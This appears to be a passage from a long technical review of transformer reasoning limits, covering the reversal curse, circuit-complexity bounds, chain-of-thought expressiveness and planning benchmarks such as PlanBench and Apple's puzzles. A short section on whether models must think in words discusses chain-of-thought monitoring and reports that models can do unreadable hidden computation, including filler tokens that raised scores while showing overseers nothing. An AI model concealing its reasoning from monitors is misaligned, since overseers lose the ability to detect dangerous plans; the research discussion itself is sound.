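A conventional transformer with 32 layers reached only 80% on the small Sudokus, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone. But the gain mostly disappeared when the researchers added the method to existing pretrained models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 46.3% to 47.0% at best, and its Sudoku score did not improve. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead. It may also be hard to add the skill after pretraining, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

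### Facts learned in one direction

Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train on every link in both directions for their largest memorised graphs to avoid the reversal curse, in which a model learns that A is B but cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023, after training language models on invented facts. A model that had learned which piece a fictitious composer wrote could not name the composer when asked about the piece.

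The phrase "A is B" is only shorthand. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a true statement. If Ann is Ben's mother, the valid reversal is that Ben is Ann's child, and the reversal curse is a failure to give such a reversal.

The reversal curse is unsurprising given next-token training. If a text says the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the loss rewards the model for predicting "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not for predicting "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. These methods can overcome the curse, but only if the model has to predict the first name as well as the second during training. Even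 then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of forming one concept of the fact. Earlier remedies include training on reversed or rearranged text, both cited in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026).

Recent models still show the effect, in a much weaker form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked that a model could complete a fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. All but one of the models did worse in reverse. The test probably understates the underlying problem, because other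 pages in the training data may state the same fact in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from several possible answers. They conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But if "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check where Oasis first played, which requires knowledge only in the original direction. So the result is also compatible with the models storing the two directions separately. Reasoning may help in a similar way, by letting the model list candidates and check each one, although Calderon and colleagues think it mainly makes stored facts easier to recall.

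### Whether reinforcement learning gets around the problem

Most of the failures on star graphs come from small models trained on a single puzzle. GPT-2 Large had been pretrained, but it dates from 2019, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test very large models. Today's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which does not use teacher forcing.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested how much this second stage adds. Their task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is closely related to the star graph, and Frydenlund notes that other researchers have turned it into a star-graph problem in which the model only has to give the first step.

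In the training data, a quarter of the answers worked through the string one digit at a time, and the rest gave only the result. After about 10 million 50-digit examples, a model trained only on next-token prediction was still no more accurate than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of such models to 100% within a small number of additional examples, as long as it did not start too early.

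Pretraining had taught the model to solve the task step by step, but the model did so only a quarter of the time, matching the share of such answers in its training data. Greedy decoding always chose the more common short answer, which was a guess. When the model sampled its answers, the long, step-by-step ones were right and half the short ones were right by luck, so 62.5% were correct overall. Long answers made up 0.25 / 0.625, or 40%, of the correct ones. If the model trains only on its correct answers, it will write long answers 40% of the time after one round and 57% after two. Greedy decoding switches to long answers once they make up about a third of the model's answers, so one round could be enough.

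Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In both cases, reinforcement learning took a method that was already in the training data and made it common.

For the star graph, this suggests that reinforcement learning would help only a model that sometimes traces the path back from the goal in writing before it answers. If the model writes nothing but the path, the reward depends only on whether it picked the right arm, so it provides no more information than the correct first step does. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, it scored 50.2% with two arms, which is about chance. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet could try working backwards, because its training data probably includes many problems solved that way in writing, while the data for a small model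 trained only on finished paths includes none.

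## How much computation fits in one pass, and what written reasoning adds

Following several links in a star graph without writing them down is serial work, meaning each step needs the result of the previous one. A transformer's number of layers limits how much serial work it can do in one forward pass.

Each layer computes the vectors at all positions at the same time, using only results from the layers below. A result from layer 5 is available in layer 6 at the earliest, so a network with 60 layers can do at most 60 rounds of attention one after another. A longer prompt increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds. Writing a token gets around this limit because the first layer can then use a result that took all 60 layers to compute.

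### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, in the order A B C D E, and a model reads a list of shuffles. The shuffle 2 3 1 4 5 moves the object in place 2 to the front, the one in place 3 to second place and the one in place 1 to third, and leaves the last two alone. Two more shuffles follow, 2 1 3 4 5 and 1 2 5 3 4:

ABCDE → BCADE → CBADE → CBEAD

If the model writes down each arrangement, every step is easy, and later steps are no harder than earlier ones. The model only has to find the latest arrangement and the next shuffle, then apply the shuffle to the arrangement.

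A model that has to answer right after reading the list needs another method, such as merging neighbouring shuffles in rounds. In the first round, the first and second shuffles become one, the third and fourth become one, and so on. Repeating this reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in 10 rounds, and a million in 20. This takes far fewer rounds than handling one shuffle per round, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

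Some tasks have a shortcut that takes the same few rounds however long the input is. In the parity task, a network can count all the 1s at once because their order does not matter. Such shortcuts also exist for shuffles of up to four objects, but nobody has found one for five objects. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in a large class, NC¹, can be turned into a list of five-object shuffles. A shortcut for these shuffles would therefore work for the whole class, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

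Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Even models with few layers solved it when they wrote out steps, but without written steps accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five places. Written steps also give a model more correct answers to learn from. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers trained other models to predict every intermediate arrangement without reading the earlier ones. Those models did not solve the task well, which suggests that the improvement comes from having the intermediate results as input.

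### The circuit bound and its assumptions

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers after one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, whatever its parameters. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1.

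The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision. For an input of n tokens, each number inside the network may have a number of bits proportional to log n. That is enough to store a position or to average over the whole text, but not to pack a long text into one vector. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. A small circuit of fixed depth can imitate each part of a layer, using threshold gates to do attention's averaging. Because the number of layers is fixed, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

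The precision assumption has held up fairly well. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far more precision than anyone could use in practice. Li and colleagues object that the 2022 proof rounds a sum only once, at the end, while real hardware rounds after every addition. They proved the bound again with repeated rounding, but only for numbers with a fixed decimal point. They also showed that if the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the network can compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class, so it cannot tell whether a symbol appears an odd or even number of times in a long enough string.

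TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding long lists of them, and Li and colleagues proved that transformers with wide enough vectors can compute everything in it. So the TC⁰ limit does not explain why a model fails at long multiplication when it writes nothing down.

Many other problems probably lie outside TC⁰, including solving systems of linear equations exactly and tracking shuffles of five objects, but this has not been proven. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that it was still open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the input length). The shuffle example depends on the stronger conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, so that was open too. Failure on long lists of shuffles is proven only for networks with a constant number of bits, where it follows from the task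 lying outside AC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that the bound concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may handle every case that people care about. They also note that it does not apply once a model reads its own output. More speculatively, they suggest that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. Since developers rely on parallel training to build very large models, making models of this kind larger would not remove these limits.

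### More written steps, more power

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute when the number of written steps grows at different rates with the length of the input. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues.

| Written steps for n tokens of input | Example with n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
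|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking shuffles |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any power of n | No fixed number | Exactly the problems in P |

Ten steps add so little because they allow so few possible chains. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With 1,000 tokens, the number of possible chains has 302 digits, which is far too many to try this way.

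To prove the result in the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote then. In Li and colleagues' simpler construction, each token gives the output of one gate in a circuit.

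Both proofs show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, and Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length. A chain of polynomial length can also be very long. A million forward passes for a 1,000-token question would take a great deal of computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect such chains to be impractical with large models.

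### What models learn for longer inputs

Even if suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. Training can only use chains up to some length, and the model must then apply the same method to longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary, the methods that should in theory generalise this way cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. The extra power in the table's lower rows exists, but a model trained on short problems may not be able to use it on long ones.

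The proof relies on C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Earlier work had shown that an idealised learner extends any method written in C-RASP to longer inputs, and results from real transformers have mostly matched this. Copying arbitrary text that contains repetitions is difficult, and so is finding the most recent of several entries about the same thing. The Turing machine construction needs this search whenever it looks up what it last wrote at a place on the tape.

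Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing how the model writes its reasoning. They give every place on the tape its own label, called a signpost token, so that the model can find it by name. They also have the model write down changes instead of values. If the entries for place 7 are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the place now holds a 1. The model can work this out by counting the entries, without knowing which came last. With this format and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. A real model would need only a limited supply, because its context window is limited.

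The researchers trained small transformers on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on problems up to twice as long. On five-object shuffles, signposts let the models generalise to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well as using signposts improved the results further. When the task was to tell whether a count was odd or even, recording changes was enough to reach twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. Signposts also helped three existing models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, when the prompt included five examples of the format.

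These were not reasoning models, and the theorem does not show that reasoning models must fail on longer problems. But long chains in practice are not good evidence against the theorem. GPT-5 maintained a running sum for more than 2,000 steps, but that task is in TC⁰, so the theorem is consistent with a model learning it in a form that extends to any length.

### Next-token probabilities that are too hard to compute

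Lin, Jaech and colleagues, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021), constructed texts whose correct next-token probabilities a network almost certainly cannot compute. Each text is a logical formula followed by values that make it true, for example

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), followed by 1101

A text that gives a formula and then a solution is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. But to predict the first digit after the formula, a model has to know whether any solution starts with 1. Given any formula, one can add a variable in front and write a new formula that is true exactly when the added variable is 1 and the old formula holds, or when every variable is 0. The new formula always has a solution, but it has one that starts with 1 only if the old formula has a solution. A model with the correct next-token probabilities could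 therefore solve the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

If no polynomial-size circuits can solve that problem, then no polynomial-size autoregressive model can assign the right probabilities to all such texts, however long developers train it. This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues proved that for some distributions, even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

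*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors, such as 8,633 = 89 × 97. These texts are easy to produce by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a model that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then factor it. No known method does this efficiently on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

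Written reasoning gets around this obstacle too, because a model can choose the primes in its chain of thought, multiply them, and only then write the text. Lin and colleagues proved that hidden tokens give an autoregressive model more power, but only if they come before the visible text. Written reasoning does not help with a number that someone else has chosen, since the model would still have to factor it.

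Lin and colleagues also consider energy-based models, which LeCun has long favoured. Such a model gives a single score to a whole text instead of a probability to each token. It can easily give a high score to every correct pair of formula and solution. But turning scores into probabilities requires adding up the scores of all possible texts, which makes generating a text hard. The difficult search moves from predicting the next token to producing a text.

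Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two kinds of model correspond exactly. For every energy-based model there is an autoregressive one with the same probabilities, and the reverse. If r is the part of the whole-text score that a token earns directly, then the autoregressive model needs the next-token score

q(text so far, token) = r(text so far, token) + V(text so far with the token added)

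where V is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the next-token scores at the following position. Since each of those scores contains a V of its own, V takes every possible continuation into account.

Suppose there are four possible two-letter texts, each weighted by the exponential of its whole-text score: "aa" has weight 1, "ab" 1, "ba" 5 and "bb" 1. The texts that start with "a" have a total weight of 2 and those that start with "b" have 6, so the model should start with "b" 75% of the time. After "b", it should choose "a" with probability 5/6. That gives "ba" a probability of 5/8, which is its share of the total weight. The probability of the first letter therefore already accounts for every possible continuation.

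So a next-token predictor can, in principle, look ahead as well as a model that scores whole texts. But the proof allows any table of next-token scores and leaves out the computation needed to fill it in. That computation can require a sum over all possible continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of just ten tokens. Lin and colleagues show that for some distributions there is probably no efficient way to avoid this sum, which is compatible with the proof because the proof sets no limit on computation.

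Blondel and colleagues also connect this to reinforcement learning, in which developers often reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal solution is an energy-based model that multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward. Training then adjusts an ordinary autoregressive model to approximate this solution. In effect, this builds the reward for a whole answer into the score of each token, including the early ones.

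### How far models get without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, returned to star graphs to measure how many steps models can learn to do in one forward pass. They asked each model only for the first step of the path and trained it on arms of a single length, so that it could not learn easier cases first.

| Model | Longest arm learned, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 |
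| Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning off | 7 |

The criterion was generous, since a length counted if the model did detectably better than guessing. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help. Models allowed to write out the path backwards from the goal solved graphs with 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

Much of the difficulty is discovering the method. Large models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could then handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to do at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included easy cases as well as hard ones. The architecture can therefore do more than the low numbers in the table indicate.

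Other researchers have measured a much wider range of tasks with the Think Fast suite, which estimates time horizons for models that aren't allowed to reason in writing. Most of its 37 benchmarks require a single-token answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 1 minute to about an hour. One forecast put the horizon at 7 minutes by 2028, which GPT-6 Astra has probably passed already. The researchers who tested it think its horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

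That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. The standard fit gave 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the confidence interval. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks it had nearly solved gave 9 minutes.

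Scores on single benchmarks don't depend on such assumptions, and many of them rose sharply.

| Accuracy without written reasoning (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

### Whether models have to think in words

Some safety researchers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the model cannot plan well without one. Xu and colleagues think their results support this approach. Astra's results weaken the case for it, because half an hour of human work can include a lot of planning.

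If the standard conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to write out intermediate steps for problems where the number of sequential steps grows with the input. A looped network, which reuses its layers, could do more of that work internally. The theorems don't require the written steps to be in words. In the Turing machine proof, the tokens record symbols and moves on a tape. A model could also use a code that no reader understands.

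No theorem shows that a model must write out its reasoning to solve a task of a given size. A person may need half an hour for a problem because people think through it one step at a time. A network might recall some of the steps and try many possibilities at once, so that it has to do few steps in sequence. That could explain why Astra does so much better at competition mathematics than at Sudoku, where each deduction often depends on the last.

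Tests with meaningless extra text also suggest that models do useful work in parallel. Li and colleagues mention an experiment from 2022 in which a model did no better when it wrote a row of dots before its answer. But adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to Astra's prompt raised its score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers gave the network more positions to compute at but no more layers, and they contained nothing about the problem that a human overseer could have read.

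## Planning: puzzle tests and signs of foresight inside the network

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The classic exercise is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose a blue block stands on an orange one, with a red and a yellow block beside them on the table, and the goal is to have orange on top of blue. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use this problem as an example. Their benchmark also contains "Mystery" versions, which keep the rules but change the words. The plan has four steps in either version:

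| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The prompt gives every rule in the new words. For instance, attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for a block with nothing on top, a block on the table and an empty hand. The goal is that "object c craves object b". An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it treats all names as arbitrary labels.

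### Retrieving plans or making them

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, holds that language models retrieve plans rather than construct them. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls this "universal approximate retrieval". The model produces a likely continuation based on the kind of text it trained on, with no guarantee that each action will be possible when its turn comes. He thinks people mistake this for planning because they often ask for plans that nobody will follow exactly. Wedding-planning advice can be useful even if two of its steps clash, but one illegal move invalidates a Blocksworld plan.

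Renaming the actions tests this idea. Remembered plans for stacking and unstacking blocks help little when the actions have names like "feast" and "succumb", but a system that works from the rules should still find the answer. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved about 35% in the plain wording and a single problem in the Mystery wording. Giving it a key that translated the Mystery words back into block terms raised its score only to 10%. Llama 3.1 405B, the best conventional model as of September 2024, solved 63% of the plain problems and 0.8% of the Mystery ones.

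That month, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the model solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the Mystery ones. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks, even in the plain wording. They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal that could not be met. The model correctly labeled 27 of these as impossible and gave a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

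Kambhampati's group changed its description to match. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) calls o1 an "approximate reasoner" that still makes mistakes, whereas the group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers. The group also suspected that o1's architecture was fundamentally new, but DeepSeek-R1 showed that this kind of ability doesn't require a new architecture, since it gained the ability through reinforcement learning without any change to the network.

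### Language models against classical planners

Classical planners search systematically through possible sequences of actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them with language models on 360 new problems from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition. The problems were far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt and no tools, each classical planner had 30 minutes, and a program checked every plan. A second round replaced all the names in the problems with random strings.

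| Problems solved, out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, despite the random names. Memory may have helped it with those four. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved 134 of their 180 problems, compared with 141 under normal names. Its total for the recognised domains also fell by seven, so recognising a domain brought no visible advantage. A system that only retrieved plans should have done badly on the unrecognised domains, so these results are hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's thesis,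 although it fits GPT-4's results well.

Results varied widely by type of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB on graphics processors.

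Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured how close Gemini 3 Pro's plans came to the shortest possible ones. In their main Blocksworld problems, the blocks needed for the goal each stand in a separate tower. The shortest plan clears all of these goal blocks and then stacks them in order:

length = 2 · (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 · (goal blocks − 1)

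Moving a block takes two actions, one to pick it up and one to put it down. If seven blocks lie on one goal block and three on another, the plan has 2 · 10 + 2 · 1 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Gemini's successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of problem size, which suggests that it works through the plan step by step in writing. When Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, Gemini still found shortest plans but began to fail at around 90 goal blocks.

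They describe the model's precision as near-perfect, but across their whole series with separate towers, it solved only about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. These problems are also easier than their size suggests, because no two goal blocks share a tower. Each problem therefore splits into independent parts, and a model that uses this needs almost no search. With two goal blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58%, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

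### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple had reached a much bleaker conclusion in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on increasingly large versions of four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Blocksworld and a game of jumping checkers. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10.

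On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

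*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that a problem with a long solution is not necessarily hard. In a preliminary test, models of the same generation could write a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves and, at three tokens per move, would exceed Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. That limit explains failures at 15 disks but not at 10, where the 1,023 moves would fit easily. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence that the models did more than recall it.

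A small error rate per move can explain more of the collapse. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right and never repairs a mistake, it will solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse when plotted by number of disks. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less near that point.

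River Crossing had a more basic problem, which was that some of the puzzles Apple's team tested were impossible. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds only three people, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. A small boat allows very few valid sequences, so the model has to search for one. With a larger boat, it can probably repeat a simple routine.

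Dellibarda Varela and colleagues partly confirmed Apple's finding on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

Later models can produce correct plans longer than those the models in Apple's study failed to produce. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, longer than the solution to Hanoi with 10 disks. But serving passengers one after another requires less bookkeeping than Hanoi, so this does not directly test Apple's result.

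Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small transformers to solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. An outside memory holds a stack of instructions, and the network receives only the top one. If that instruction is to move five disks to another peg, the network replaces it with three: move four disks out of the way, move the largest, and move the four back on top. This continues until only single moves are left. The network learned this method from training examples of these replacements rather than discovering it. But it could carry out a very long plan when it did not have to keep track of its place in an ever longer text.

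### Foresight inside the network

These tests judge the finished plan, but researchers have also looked inside models for signs of a plan before it appears in the text. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line, and the model then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the team suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Although the model produces one token at a time, its choice of an early word can depend on a word it has not written yet.

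*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much less foresight in chains of thought. The researchers trained a small add-on network, called a probe, to predict the final answer from a model's internal vectors at each point in its reasoning. One of their 12 tasks was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. The probe's predictions stayed close to chance until the model had counted the last digit, then became more than 90% accurate. On easier questions, the first few tokens sometimes gave a rough hint of the answer. The researchers conclude that models plan only a step or so ahead.

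That conclusion may be too strong, because the probe tests for the answer, not the method. A person counting digits knows from the start how to proceed but cannot know the result until the last digit. Similarly, a model could have a complete plan for its reasoning without any trace of the final answer.

The wrong answers in *The Depth Ceiling* are better evidence of planning that stops partway. When Xu and colleagues tested their models on star graphs with longer arms than those in training, the models mostly named a point on the correct arm, but too far from the start. They apparently traced the path back from the goal and stopped before reaching the start. In a small transformer that had learned the task, attention also concentrated on the links between the goal and the start.

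The model has to do more work to find the ending in the odd-or-even count than in the rhyme. It can recall a rhyme for "grab it" directly, even six or seven words before writing it. The count takes a chain of steps, each of which depends on the last. This agrees with the limits on a single forward pass. Models can plan many words ahead when the ending is easy to find, but they need to write out the steps when finding it takes many in sequence.

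Written reasoning also seems to change how a model represents the problem. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that solved 96% of four-block problems in plain wording and 35% in the original Mystery wording. They invented more sets of names for the same actions and recorded the model's internal vectors for each name as it reasoned. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the vectors for different names of the same action became more alike. Accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43% when the researchers took vectors from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones. The model therefore seems to infer what "attack" means in the puzzle and use that meaning, rather than only retrieving a plan.

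QwQ's base model, which had no reasoning training, showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ's reasoning. It could already adapt its representations, but would not have written such a long text by itself. Accuracy also ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the choice of names. Names such as "open" and "close", which suggest rules of their own, were among the hardest. Some of the difficulty of Mystery Blocksworld may therefore come from misleading words, and not just from the loss of familiar ones.

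### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

A planner also needs to recognise whether a plan works. Kambhampati reported that models did worse when they criticised their own plans, because they rejected good plans and accepted bad ones. Developers can use an outside program to check plans instead. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked when a transformer trained on short plans could learn to judge long ones correctly too. They used C-RASP, the small programming language for describing what transformers compute.

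The answer depends largely on whether the model can check the plan by counting. In Blocksworld, an action always changes every fact it affects, since the blue block can't be put on the orange one when it is already there. To find out whether blue is on orange after 1,000 actions, the model can start with 1 if it was there at the beginning and 0 if not, add 1 each time an action puts it there, and subtract 1 each time an action removes it. The total is always 1 if blue is on orange and 0 if not. Attention can count like this over a text of any length, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that an idealised learner can extend the method from short plans to long ones.

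Counting doesn't work if actions can be redundant. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag, even if there is one already, and another removes all the red balls. After three additions and one removal, the count is 2, but the bag is empty if the removal came last. The model has to find the latest relevant action, and transformers often fail to do this reliably on longer inputs. If an action flips a light switch, the model instead has to work out whether the number of flips was odd or even. For some domains of both kinds, the idealised learner has no method that extends to longer plans.

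Experiments with trained transformers agreed with the theory. A model can therefore handle longer plans much better in one planning problem than in another, even if the two look equally simple to a person. However, the theorems cover only checking a finished plan, and a model that can check plans may still be unable to find one.

### Whether scale is enough

Song, Han and Goodman argue in their 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that scale alone is unlikely to remove the failures they describe. The planning results support this if scale means a larger network trained on more text. Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-4o learned to plan only two steps further on star graphs than a tiny transformer did. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 of the 360 competition problems, and none when the names were random. GPT-5 solved 205 with the original names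 and 152 with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think this jump probably came from training GPT-5 to reason.

The same scores are evidence against the stronger claim that these failures are built into models that write one token at a time. DeepSeek-R1 writes that way and solved 93 of the problems with random names. The biggest gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before the answer, and developers can scale up both.

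## Why language models state falsehoods, and whether prediction is to blame

Stating a birthday requires only the right fact and no planning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

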